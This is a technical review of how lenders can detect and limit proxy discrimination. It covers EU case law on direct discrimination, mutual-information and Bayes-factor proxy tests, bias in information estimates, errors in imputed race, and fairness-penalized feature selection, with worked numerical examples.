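European law classifies discrimination differently from US law. *Indirect discrimination* resembles disparate impact, and a lender can justify it. *Direct discrimination*, which means treating someone worse on grounds of a protected characteristic, generally allows no justification and, unlike its US counterpart, does not require intent. Weerts and colleagues argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly through a proxy if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic and has a significant influence on the outcome. The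 EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy this way since *Dekker* (1990), when it held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct sex discrimination.

British courts have defined the link narrowly. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, although it need not disadvantage the whole group. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out because of the difference, which was enough to establish the link. The Court of Justice went further in *WABE* (2021), finding that a workplace ban on conspicuous, large-sized religious, political or philosophical signs was liable to be direct discrimination because some religions require their members to wear such signs, even though a person might also wear one for political reasons.

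From cases like these, Weerts and colleagues infer that the criterion must be one that would not have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic, and that a statistical association is not enough. "Husband" and "wife" almost certainly meet this standard, because a person of the other sex would have had the other label. Country of birth probably does not meet it for ethnicity, even though all 23 people born in Laos in the Adult data are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. The Court held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that no one may presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth. A postal code that is merely correlated with ethnicity would normally fall under indirect discrimination, which a lender can try to justify.

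On this reading, a European lender whose model gives husbands better scores than wives could not defend itself by showing that the role predicts repayment within each sex, although that would clear the feature under the Federal Reserve's definition. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no court has spelled out the standard they propose and that the case law is sometimes inconsistent. They also leave open how many features a court would combine into a single proxy, which matters a great deal for models with hundreds of inputs.

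## Measuring how much one feature reveals about group membership

The quantitative review that American lenders described checks for features highly correlated with a protected characteristic. An information-theoretic screen uses mutual information instead of correlation. For each feature, the analyst counts the people in each combination of feature value and group, converts the counts to proportions, computes I(X;A), and flags the feature if the result exceeds a threshold. The screen needs no label or model, so a lender can run it before training. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it also handles unordered categories such as occupation.

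The threshold can't be the same number of bits for every group, because I(X;A) never exceeds the entropy H(A), which is low for small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, H(A) is 0.081 bits, so even a feature that reveals membership perfectly would pass a threshold of 0.1 bits. Dividing I(X;A) by H(A) fixes this, because the result is the share of the uncertainty about group membership that the feature removes. In the Adult data, for example, household role removes 42% of the uncertainty about sex.

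### Rare but revealing values

Mutual information is an average over people, which is easier to see if one rearranges the formula:

I(X;A) = Σ p(x) D(x), where D(x) = Σ p(a|x) log₂ [ p(a|x) / p(a) ]

D(x) measures how much the mix of groups among people with value x differs from the mix in the population, and p(x) is the share of people who have that value. A value that identifies someone's group almost perfectly has a large D(x), but it adds little to the total if few people have it.

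*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes testing a feature's most revealing value instead of the average. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace in the United States. Upstart funded the research, has patent applications pending on the methods, and stands to gain if lenders adopt them.

The analyst tests one group at a time. For a categorical feature, the analyst finds the share of group members among the people with each value. For a numeric feature, the analyst sorts the records, cuts them into equal-sized regions (ten in Sharma's experiments), and finds the share in each. The test statistic is the largest share, and the feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T. The result depends heavily on the size of the regions. If one region contains everyone, the statistic equals the group's share of the population, and if each region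 contains one person, it is always 100%.

T depends on the group's share of the population, π. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in a region belongs to the group are the odds for the whole population, π/(1−π), multiplied by a *Bayes factor*, B. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two proportions: the share of members who fall in the region, and the share of non-members who do. If T were 95% for everyone, a group making up half the population would need a Bayes factor of 19 to reach it. A group with a 3% share would need 614, and a majority of 80% would need only 4.75. Proxies for small groups would almost never be caught. Sharma therefore fixes B and lets the threshold vary:

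T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. The lender still has to choose B, and interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that regulators have offered little concrete guidance. Sharma suggests looking at the Bayes factors of features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. That would make the test consistent with past practice, but would also carry over any past mistakes.

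To compare this test with older measures, Sharma generated data sets of 10,000 records in which a fifth of the people belonged to the group. One feature was smooth, with membership rising steadily along its range. Another had a pocket in the middle, a tenth of the records wide, where members were concentrated. A third was a yes/no feature with a revealing value that only 1% of people had. The older measures were mutual information and four others:

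- Cramér's V, which rescales the chi-square statistic to run from 0 to 1.
- AUC, the probability that the feature ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance.
- The absolute value of the ordinary correlation.
- Distance correlation, which also responds to non-linear links.

The table gives some of the results, with mutual information converted from nats to bits.

| Feature | Group share built into its most revealing region | Sharma's statistic | Mutual information (bits) | Cramér's V | AUC | Correlation | Distance correlation |
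|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, weak | 33% | 0.31 | 0.020 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Smooth, strong | 83% | 0.81 | 0.294 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Pocket | 83% | 0.78 | 0.141 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Rare value | 83% | 0.74 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rare value, stronger | 96% | 0.92 | 0.020 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The first and last rows have the same mutual information, 0.014 nats or 0.020 bits, but Sharma's statistic peaks at 31% group members for the smooth feature and 92% for the rare value. These figures are slightly below the built-in shares, apparently because they are the lower ends of confidence intervals. Learning that somebody has the rare value gives about 2 bits of information about their group, but only 1 person in 100 has it, so it adds just 0.02 bits to the average.

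A rule based on the weak smooth feature could create an approval gap of about 17 points. Rejecting everyone with the rare value would create a gap of just under 5 points, because only about 5% of the group has it. A lender worried about disparate impact therefore has more reason to examine the smooth feature. The rare value matters more for disparate treatment, because a flexible model can single out the people who have it, nearly all of whom belong to one group.

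The comparison also favours Sharma's statistic by design. Sharma defines a feature's strength as the Bayes factor of its most revealing region, which is what the statistic estimates, so its similar readings for features of different shapes are expected. The pocket also fills exactly one of the ten regions. If it were split evenly between two regions, the group's share in each would be about 48% and the feature would pass. Overlapping regions would fix this, as Sharma notes, but they require many more tests, which raises the risk of false alarms. Mutual information does reasonably well on the pocket, at 0.141 bits, but correlation and AUC miss it.

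Sharma then applied the test, with B = 19, to the Adult census data that Weerts and colleagues had scored with mutual information. The test flagged "husband", "wife" and work in private household service, an occupation with 242 people in the data, 94% of them women. That occupation, treated as a yes/no feature, has only about 0.006 bits of mutual information with sex.

Among countries of birth, the United States carries the most information about whether someone is Asian or Pacific Islander, at 0.05 bits, but only because so few people born there (1%) belong to the group. Birth in Vietnam carries less than 0.01 bits, although 98% of people born there belong to the group.

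The varying threshold gives odd results for very small and very large groups. People whose race the census recorded as "other" are 0.8% of the data, so their threshold is 14%, and the test flags birth in Ecuador even though 33 of the 45 people born there are not in the group. A European court applying the standard that Weerts and colleagues infer from the case law would be unlikely to see birth in Ecuador as inextricably linked to the "other" category. White people are 86% of the data, so their threshold is 99%, which no value of any feature reaches.

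Sharma's test covers only single features, and comes with a method for altering flagged features instead of deleting them. It excludes values with fewer than 30 records because small samples produce extreme shares by chance, and a test that selects the largest share tends to select those. This minimum rules out birth in Cambodia and birth in Laos, which would otherwise count as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander.

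### Information that appears by chance

Mutual information has a similar problem. A lender never knows the true probabilities p(x,a), so it estimates mutual information from the proportions in its records, and the estimate is too high on average. Suppose two groups of equal size are spread evenly over 1,000 ZIP codes, so that ZIP code reveals nothing about group, and the lender has ten applicants from each code. In about a third of the codes, the applicants will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly by chance. Every uneven split raises the estimate, whichever group has more applicants, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains the same problem in neuroscience, where chance differences between recordings make a neuron seem more informative than it is.

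If X has |X| possible values, A has |A| groups and there are N records, the estimate is too high by approximately

(|X| − 1)(|A| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives this from an older result, which is that an entropy estimated from N records is too low by about (k − 1)/(2N) nats when there are k categories. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(A) − H(X,A). The joint entropy H(X,A) has |X| × |A| categories, so its estimate falls short by the most, and since it enters with a minus sign, the total comes out too high:

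[ (|X||A| − 1) − (|X| − 1) − (|A| − 1) ] / (2N) = (|X| − 1)(|A| − 1) / (2N) nats

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. With two groups and 10,000 records, a ZIP code feature that has 1,000 values and reveals nothing about group membership would still have an estimated mutual information of 999 / (20,000 × 0.693), or about 0.07 bits. That is more than three times the mutual information of the stronger rare value in Sharma's experiment. For two groups of equal size, a true value of 0.07 bits would permit an approval gap of about 31 percentage points. A yes/no feature in the same records would gain only 0.00007 bits by chance. A lender that ranked features by estimated mutual information would therefore tend to put those with many values at the top, whether or not they revealed anything about group membership.

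The bias also matters for small tables when the true value is low. Bâ simulates a motor insurance portfolio with three classes of driver age and four of claim severity, where the true mutual information between age and severity is 0.0097 nats. With 100 records, the bias is about 0.03 nats, three times the true value.

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias, which brings the average estimate close to the true value in Bâ's simulations. This helps most with samples of 200 or fewer and makes little difference from 500 upwards. But those simulations use a table with 12 cells, and a real ZIP code feature may have thousands, many of them empty. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports that, for neural networks, the standard correction was about 0.1 bits with plenty of data but averaged 3.7 bits with sparse data. The larger corrections pushed some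 estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Some more sophisticated corrections also failed, but without producing an impossible number that would alert the analyst.

A *permutation test* does not rely on the approximation. The analyst shuffles the group labels among the applicants and recomputes the mutual information. Shuffling keeps the number of people in each group and each ZIP code but destroys any link between the two. *Collective is different* (2025) uses the same procedure to check estimates of the information that cells share. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much mutual information chance tends to produce in that data set. If the real estimate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test does not measure the size of the link, and with millions of records even a trivial link will pass.

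Even after correction, features with many values can rank too high. Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, points out that subtracting the bias fixes the average of the estimates but not their spread, which also grows with the number of values. For a feature unrelated to group, the standard deviation of the estimate is about √(d/2)/N nats, where d = (|X| − 1)(|A| − 1). Steck proposes ranking features by a *standardized information* score instead, with Î, the estimated mutual information, in nats:

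√(2NÎ) − √d

Suppose that in 10,000 records the estimate for ZIP code is 0.078 bits and the estimate for a yes/no feature is 0.002 bits. Subtracting the bias leaves about 0.006 bits for ZIP code and 0.002 for the yes/no feature, so ZIP code still ranks first. But its standardized score is only 1.3, compared with 4.3 for the yes/no feature. If neither feature were related to group, a ZIP code estimate this high would occur by chance in about one in 30 samples, and a yes/no estimate this high in less than one in a million.

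Standardizing penalizes features with many values more heavily. This is a drawback for a fairness screen because those features include ZIP code, which many lenders most want to check. *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (2015) offers an alternative that lets the analyst choose the size of the penalty.

Continuous features such as income are also difficult to measure because almost every applicant has a different value. If the analyst treats each income as its own category, income appears to identify everyone's group perfectly. Analysts usually sort incomes into bins instead, but the estimate then depends on the bins chosen. Wide bins can hide a real link between income and group, while narrow bins again inflate the estimate through chance patterns. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) notes that many binning schemes exist and that it is not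 clear which gives the least biased estimate.

The most common alternative is the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which uses the distance from each record to its nearest neighbours. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes this as using bins of adaptive size, small where records are dense and large where they are sparse. The basic version compares two continuous variables, so a lender would need a variant for categories such as race. The analyst must also choose how many neighbours to use.

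### Which group loses

A high mutual information score does not show which group a feature value points to, or whether that group gains or loses from it. The first question has a simple answer. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, use a signed score to construct fair predictions, and it works equally well for describing features. For groups 1 and 2 it is

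Δ(x) = P(A=1|x) / P(A=1) − P(A=2|x) / P(A=2)

The score is positive if the value x is more common in group 1 and negative if it is more common in group 2. In the neighbourhood example, the score is 1.2 for area 1 and −1.2 for area 2. Which group is disadvantaged depends on how the bank uses the information. The bank disadvantages group 2 if it favours applicants from area 1, and group 1 if it avoids them.

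Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, bring the model in. They start with a trained model and two groups, 0 and 1, and ask how the mix of features in group 0 would have to change for the groups to become more alike. They multiply the share of group 0 with each set of feature values, p(x|A=0), by

1 + ε f(x)

where ε is a small positive number and f, the *correction function*, averages zero over group 0, so that the shares still add up to one. If f(x) is positive, people with features x should become more common in group 0, and if it is negative they should become rarer. The best correction function is the one that closes the gap fastest. The gap is a weighted sum of the difference between the groups' features and the difference between their decisions, and the analyst chooses the weights.

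Wang and colleagues prove that the best function combines the log odds that someone with features x belongs to group 0 with the score the model gives x. An analyst therefore needs only two ordinary predictive models, one for the decision and one for group membership, and can use them without estimating the full joint distribution. If the analyst cares only about the difference in decisions, the group model affects only the sign.

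One application of the method uses the COMPAS data, Florida records published by ProPublica that show whether people were arrested again within two years. A model trained on 5,278 of the records, without race, gave Black people an average predicted risk of 0.54 and white people 0.44. The correction function had a similar distribution whatever a person's length of stay, but it shifted with the number of prior offences. Its lowest values were for Black men under 25 with a felony charge and more than three priors, and its highest were for Black women over 45 with a misdemeanour charge and no priors. The disparity would therefore shrink fastest if the first profile became rarer among Black people in the data and the second more common. This means that prior offences push Black people's predicted risk up relative to white people's.

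Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method more than they tested it. They fitted both models to the whole data set and did not check whether removing prior offences would narrow the gap. The method also needs a trained model, so it cannot replace a screen that a lender runs before training one.

### When the lender has to guess group membership

The calculations so far require each applicant's group, which American lenders outside the mortgage market usually have to estimate. The standard method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r:

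P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) P(g|r) / Σ P(r′|s) P(g|r′)

P(r|s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g|r) is the share of the group that lives in that area. Both come from census data. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and the rest belong to group 2, and the applicant lives in an area that is home to 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. The probability that the applicant belongs to group 1 is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not true where relatives live near one another.

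Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. It classified 81% of them correctly, but it labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and about a quarter of the people it labelled Black were not Black.

If such errors were random, they would make features look less revealing than they are. By the data-processing inequality, a feature cannot carry more information about a randomly garbled version of A than about A itself. In the neighbourhood example, assigning a random 10% of people to the wrong group would cut the measured information from 0.278 to 0.173 bits. Sharma shows the same effect on the proxy test. Suppose half the population belongs to the group, and the estimator gives members a 90% probability of belonging and non-members 10%. A region where 95% of people are members would appear to have only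 86%. That is below the 95% threshold for B = 19, so the test would miss a real proxy.

Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold by the same amount. If μ₁ is the average estimated probability for true members and μ₀ the average for non-members, the new threshold is Tμ₁ + (1 − T)μ₀, which is 86% in this case. A lender can measure μ₁ and μ₀ on a sample of people whose group it knows. But the remedy assumes that these averages are the same for every value of the feature.

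According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassifies the race of about 15% of voters in Florida, and it often mistakes members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods for white people. These errors can exaggerate the link between race and anything related to wealth, because the people the method labels Black are disproportionately from poorer areas.

Xin and colleagues linked the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for people of their age and sex in their ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the imputation errors had occurred at the observed rates but otherwise at random, the measured difference would have shrunk to $1.71. The imputed labels instead produced a difference of $3.42, because both the errors and the premiums varied with the ZIP code's racial composition and wealth. For Asian voters, the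 imputed labels reduced the difference from $2.04 to $1.77. A lender that tested a feature like this premium against imputed race could not assume that the result was too low or too high.

The screen fails when the feature being tested is also used to impute group membership. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and the low-income one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the first and no one in the second, so the true gap between the groups' approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only where people live assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood and measures a gap of 100 points.

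The effect on mutual information is even greater. Neighbourhood carries about 0.12 bits of information about a person's true group but a full bit about the imputed group, because the auditor used neighbourhood to assign it. Neighbourhood would therefore appear as a perfect proxy in the screen, as it would for any pair of neighbourhoods with different majorities, even if one was 51% group a and the other 49%.

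Adding surnames does not necessarily help. In the high-income neighbourhood, a person still has a 61% probability of belonging to group a even if only 40% of people with their surname do. If no surname points more strongly towards group b, the auditor will assign everyone there to group a, as before. Sharma's adjustment fails here too, because both members and non-members of group a get a higher probability of belonging to it if they live where it is common.

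Chen and colleagues found the same exaggeration in about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012 for mortgages, a type of loan for which lenders do record race. They imputed race from the applicant's census tract, a small area used for census statistics, and assigned a label only if the probability exceeded a cutoff. This method overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black and Hispanic ones, and higher cutoffs increased the overstatement. A 90% cutoff also left 63% of applications without a label, and the rest came from the most segregated places.

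An auditor can avoid hard labels by using the probabilities as weights, so that each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b. In the example, this gives the correct values of 40 points for the gap and 0.12 bits. In the mortgage data, weighting understated the gaps because applicants of different races in the same tract did not have equal chances of approval.

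Weighting by location has a more basic limitation as a screen, because the 0.12 bits come only from census figures for the two neighbourhoods. Those figures describe residents, who may differ from the people who apply for loans there. To test a location feature on its own applicants, a lender needs to know some applicants' race from another source. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, for compliance purposes only, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

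## Choosing features by predictive value minus group information

Another family of methods scores each feature by how much it reveals about the label Y, minus a penalty for how much it reveals about the protected attribute A. A screen based on I(X;A) alone treats a strong predictor of repayment and a useless one alike if they are equally informative about A, but this score ranks the strong predictor higher.

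The usual starting point is *minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance* selection, or mRMR, which Hanchuan Peng and Chris Ding proposed in 2003 for choosing informative genes. If many genes are active together, the ten that look best individually may all carry the same information. mRMR therefore adds features one at a time, and subtracts from each candidate's relevance its average overlap with the features already chosen. *Improving Mutual Information based Feature Selection by Boosting Unique Relevance* (2022) gives the score of a candidate Xₖ as

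J(Xₖ) = I(Xₖ;Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Xₖ;Xⱼ)

where S is the set chosen so far, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over those features. The fair version subtracts a third quantity:

J(Xₖ) = I(Xₖ;Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Xₖ;Xⱼ) − λ I(Xₖ;A)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how many bits of information about repayment the lender will give up to avoid one bit about group membership. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary mRMR.

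### The greedy algorithm

Ideally the lender would compare every possible set of features. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) notes that finding the set of a given size with the most information about Y is generally NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. With 40 candidates there are about 848 million sets of ten. A *greedy* algorithm picks the best next feature at each step and never looks further ahead, so it needs only 355 scores to choose ten. It works as follows:

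1. From the training records, estimate each candidate's information about Y and about A, and the information that each pair of candidates share.
2. Start with an empty set. Add the candidate with the highest value of I(Xₖ;Y) − λI(Xₖ;A), since there is nothing yet for it to overlap with.
3. Score every remaining candidate with the full formula.
4. Add the one with the highest score, and return to step 3.
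5. Stop when the set reaches a chosen size, or when no remaining candidate has a positive score.

The second stopping rule makes sense only because of the penalties. As *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2009) points out, adding a feature can never reduce the information a feature set carries about Y, so relevance alone gives no reason to stop.

The same paper explains that the greedy algorithm can go wrong because it never removes a feature, even one that later additions make useless, and the best set may not contain the feature that looked best at the start. The paper recommends letting the algorithm drop features as it goes, which takes little extra computation. It advises against starting from the full set and removing features, because that would require estimating mutual information for all the features jointly. The Shapley-based scores of Khodadadian and colleagues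 do not depend on the order of selection because they average over subsets.

Estimation errors also affect the scores. Mutual information estimates tend to be too high for features with many values, such as ZIP code, so both the reward and the penalty for ZIP code may partly reflect chance.

Researchers have adapted this method to different kinds of data. *Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2021) handles data without labels. Its method rewards a set of features for preserving the similarities between people in the original data, and penalizes it for matching the similarities in their protected attributes. It measures both with kernel alignment, which can detect non-linear links. *Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024) handles features that arrive one at a time, as they might if a lender kept buying new data.

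### Two features in the neighbourhood

In the neighbourhood example, area is the bank's only feature. Suppose the bank now also learns whether each applicant saves regularly (feature W). Half of all applicants save, and saving is independent of both area and group. Among savers 58% repay, compared with 42% of everyone else, so W carries about 0.0185 bits of information about repayment. The table gives the scores for the first pick.

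| Feature | Bits about repayment | Bits about group | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.0290 | 0.2781 | 0.0290 | 0.0151 | −0.0266 |
| W | 0.0185 | 0 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 |

If the algorithm considers only relevance, it picks area. The two features tie when λ is (0.0290 − 0.0185)/0.2781, or about 0.04, and the algorithm picks W when λ is larger. A bank that uses only W approves the savers and rejects everyone else. Its accuracy is 58% instead of 60%, and the approval gap falls from 60 points to zero because the groups save at the same rate.

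This result depends on the bank stopping at one feature. Suppose it wants two, with λ at 0.05. After W, area still scores 0.0151, because it doesn't overlap with W and its penalty is smaller than its relevance. The algorithm adds it. If the effects of area and saving on repayment simply add up, the repayment rates are:

- 68% for savers in area 1
- 52% for other applicants in area 1
- 48% for savers in area 2
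- 32% for other applicants in area 2

The most accurate rule again approves everyone in area 1 and nobody in area 2. W now has no effect on any decision, and the approval gap is back to 60 points. Lowering a proxy to second in the ranking does little good if the bank uses the top two features. To exclude area altogether, λ has to exceed 0.0290/0.2781, or about 0.10, so that area's score is negative.

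A third feature, the applicant's school district, shows what the redundancy term does. Suppose the district boundaries match the area boundaries exactly, so that district duplicates area. With λ at zero, the two tie for first place. If the algorithm picks area, ranking by relevance alone would put district next, at 0.0290 bits, ahead of W, even though district adds no new information. mRMR subtracts the 1 bit that district shares with area, which gives district a score of −0.971, so the algorithm adds W instead.

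The redundancy term keeps out the second copy, but this doesn't make the selection fairer, because the first copy already carries all 0.278 bits about group. The term can also outweigh the others. The features in this example carry only a few hundredths of a bit about repayment, so a new feature that was as relevant as area and shared only 0.03 bits with it would get a negative score, even if it carried no information about group.

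### Penalizing I(X;A) or I(X;A|Y)

A lender that wants equalized odds can replace the penalty λI(X;A) with λI(X;A|Y). By the data-processing inequality, I(X;A) limits departures from demographic parity. Applying the inequality separately to people who repay and people who default gives

I(Ŷ;A|Y) ≤ I(X;A|Y)

so I(X;A|Y) limits departures from equalized odds. Both limits concern the whole selected set, and scoring features one at a time controls the set's information only indirectly.

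The choice between I(X;A) and I(X;A|Y) hardly matters for area, where they are 0.278 and 0.268 bits. I(X;A) can never exceed I(X;A|Y) by more than I(Y;A), the information that the label carries about group, and in that town I(Y;A) is only 0.010 bits.

The two penalties can disagree when groups repay at very different rates. Take another invented town, with two groups of equal size that attend separate schools. In group 1, 70% repay, and in group 2, 30% do. The bank can use one of two features:

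- **Bill record.** In both groups, 70% of the people who would repay have a clean record of paying household bills, as do 30% of those who would default.
- **Class rank.** This records whether the applicant finished in the top half of their class. In group 1, 45 of every 50 people in the top half repay, and 25 of every 50 in the bottom half. In group 2 the figures are 25 and 5.

Either feature lets the bank predict repayment with 70% accuracy, by approving people with a clean record or people in the top half.

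| | Bill record | Class rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about repayment | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Bits about group | 0.019 | 0 |
| Bits about group, once repayment is known | 0 | 0.028 |
| Approved, groups 1 and 2 | 58% and 42% | 50% and 50% |
| Approved among those who would repay | 70% and 70% | 64% and 83% |
| Approved among those who would default | 30% and 30% | 17% and 36% |

Since the features are equally relevant, the penalty determines which one is chosen for any λ above zero. A penalty on I(X;A) selects class rank, which gives demographic parity because half of every class is in the top half. But a group 1 applicant who would repay is then less likely to get a loan than a group 2 applicant who would also repay. A penalty on I(X;A|Y) selects the bill record, so equally creditworthy people are treated alike, but an approval gap of 16 points remains between the groups.

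The two penalties serve different goals, so neither choice is a mistake, but the conditional penalty relies more heavily on the label. It does not penalize any difference between groups that matches a difference in recorded repayment. If the records misstate repayment more for one group than for the other, it will not penalize features for reproducing that error.

### Compressing features instead of choosing among them

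Selection either keeps a feature or drops it. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, instead convert all the features into a new variable, U, and give the model only that. They look for the conversion P(U|X) that maximizes I(U;Y) subject to two limits:

I(A;U|Y) ≤ C

I(X;U) ≤ D

The limit C controls the departure from equalized odds. The limit D restricts how much detail U can carry about each person, to stop the model from fitting noise. The final decision is whichever label is more probable given U. Feature selection is the special case where U is a subset of the original columns.

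In the neighbourhood example, one possible U is a blurred version of area, which reports the wrong area for a random 25% of applicants. Blurring cuts the information about group, given repayment, from 0.268 to 0.062 bits, and the information about repayment from 0.029 to 0.007 bits. If the bank approves everyone whose reported area is area 1, the approval gap is 30 points and accuracy is 55%. Feature selection has no such middle option when area is the only feature, since the bank must either keep area or decide without any information about applicants. But with blurring, two neighbours with identical applications can get different decisions, and the bank would find it hard to explain why to the one it rejected.

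To find U, Ghassami and colleagues combine the goal and the limits into one expression to minimize:

αI(X;U) + βI(A;U|Y) − I(U;Y)

The weights α and β play the same role as λ. The algorithm repeatedly updates three distributions in turn: the conversion, the overall distribution of U, and the probability of each label given U. Ghassami and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point when β is small enough. That point may not be the best solution, so they advise running the algorithm from several starting points.

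They also suggest that the failure to converge at larger values of β may reflect an inherent limit on how fair a predictor of a given accuracy can be. The failure doesn't establish this, because an algorithm can miss a solution that exists. Any such limit must apply to fairness and accuracy together, since a U that is the same for everyone always satisfies I(A;U|Y) = 0. The model also assumes that A is independent of Y once X is known. Ghassami and colleagues argue that otherwise the protected attribute would be a direct cause of the label, and using it would not be discriminatory, which many people would dispute. They left tests on real data for future work.

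### Guarantees for greedy selection

How far greedy selection can fall short of the best feature set depends on whether the objective has diminishing returns. A function f of a set of features has diminishing returns, or is *submodular*, if adding a feature to a small set always raises f by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if f also never falls when a feature is added, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value possible for a set of that size.

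Mutual information with the label, I(X_S;Y), is not submodular in general, because two features can be informative together even if neither is informative alone. It is submodular under the naive Bayes assumption that features are independent among people with the same label. Lending data will often violate this assumption because, for example, income and rent are likely to be related among people who repay.

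Subtracting a fairness penalty λI(Xₖ;A) for each chosen feature preserves diminishing returns, but adding a feature can now lower the total, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies. Two groups of researchers avoid this by using fairness to restrict which features the algorithm may choose, instead of putting a penalty in the objective.

Kazemi, Zadimoghaddam and Karbasi (2017), in *Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization at Scale*, consider a firm that selects features and later learns that some are unacceptable. Their algorithm keeps a reserve of features from which the firm can build a good set after up to d deletions. It fills part of the reserve by picking at random from large pools of features with similar value, so any given deletion is unlikely to remove a chosen feature. If the objective is submodular and never falls when a feature is added, the final set achieves on average at least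 1/2 − δ times the best value possible without the deleted features. The user sets δ, and smaller values require a larger reserve.

They tested the method on the Adult census data, which has 113 yes/no features and 16,281 test cases. They deleted ten features on subjects such as sex, race, nationality and marital status, and used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict income.

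| Features given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 113 | 83.0% |
| Best five by greedy selection, before deletion | 79.6% |
| Best five by greedy selection, rerun after deletion | 79.3% |
| Five from the reserve, after deletion | 79.1% |

Deleting the features lowered accuracy by at most half a point, but accuracy was low to begin with. About three-quarters of the people in the data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. Rerunning the greedy algorithm also did slightly better than using the reserve, and it is quick to do with 113 features. The method did better on a second data set, on crime in US communities, where its prediction error after deletions was 0.163, compared with 0.199 for the rerun greedy algorithm. Kazemi and colleagues think this may be because only their methods picked the shares of divorced men and women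 as features.

On the Adult data, the ten deletions also exceeded the three the algorithm was set to withstand, so the guarantee did not cover the result. More importantly, the experiments measured only prediction, so they show that a model can lose these features without losing much accuracy, but not that its decisions differ less between groups.

Quinzan, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Feature Selection with Fairness Constraints*, let the user specify which sets of features are acceptable. The main condition is that every subset of an acceptable set must also be acceptable. One example uses surveys by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues and accepts a set only if enough people consider every feature in it fair. Another sorts features into clusters and limits how many can be chosen from each, so a lender could allow only one location feature. A limit of the form I(X_S;A) ≤ C would also meet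 the subset condition, because removing features from a set never increases its information about group membership.

Their objective is the improvement in a fitted model, such as a logistic regression, and it need not be submodular. The guaranteed share of the best possible value is

[1/(1 + p)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − ε)² m³/M³)]

Here p measures how irregular the family of acceptable sets is. It is the largest ratio, over all pools of features, between the sizes of two acceptable sets to which no other feature from the pool can be added. ε trades quality for speed, and m and M are lower and upper bounds on how sharply the model's fit curves as its coefficients change. In the most favourable case, with p = 1, m = M and ε close to zero, the guarantee is about 32%. If m is half of M, it drops to 6%. With two identical features, such as area and the matching school district, m can be zero, which makes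 the guarantee worthless. The algorithm may still do much better in practice. On the COMPAS data, Quinzan and colleagues found it nearly as accurate as the best acceptable set. The racial difference in error rates grew as they relaxed the survey threshold.

### How selection performs in tests

Ordinary feature selection can change disparity unpredictably, which is one reason to include a fairness term. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested standard selectors, which ignore the protected attribute, on several common data sets. With logistic regression on the Adult data, keeping a fixed number of top-ranked features produced changes of both +0.23 and −0.08 in a measure of the difference between groups' error rates, while accuracy fell by no more than 2 points. On a bank marketing data set, keeping a fixed percentage of the features produced changes of +0.96 and −0.06, and accuracy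 fell by 3 to 5 points. An engineer who monitored only accuracy might miss these changes in disparity.

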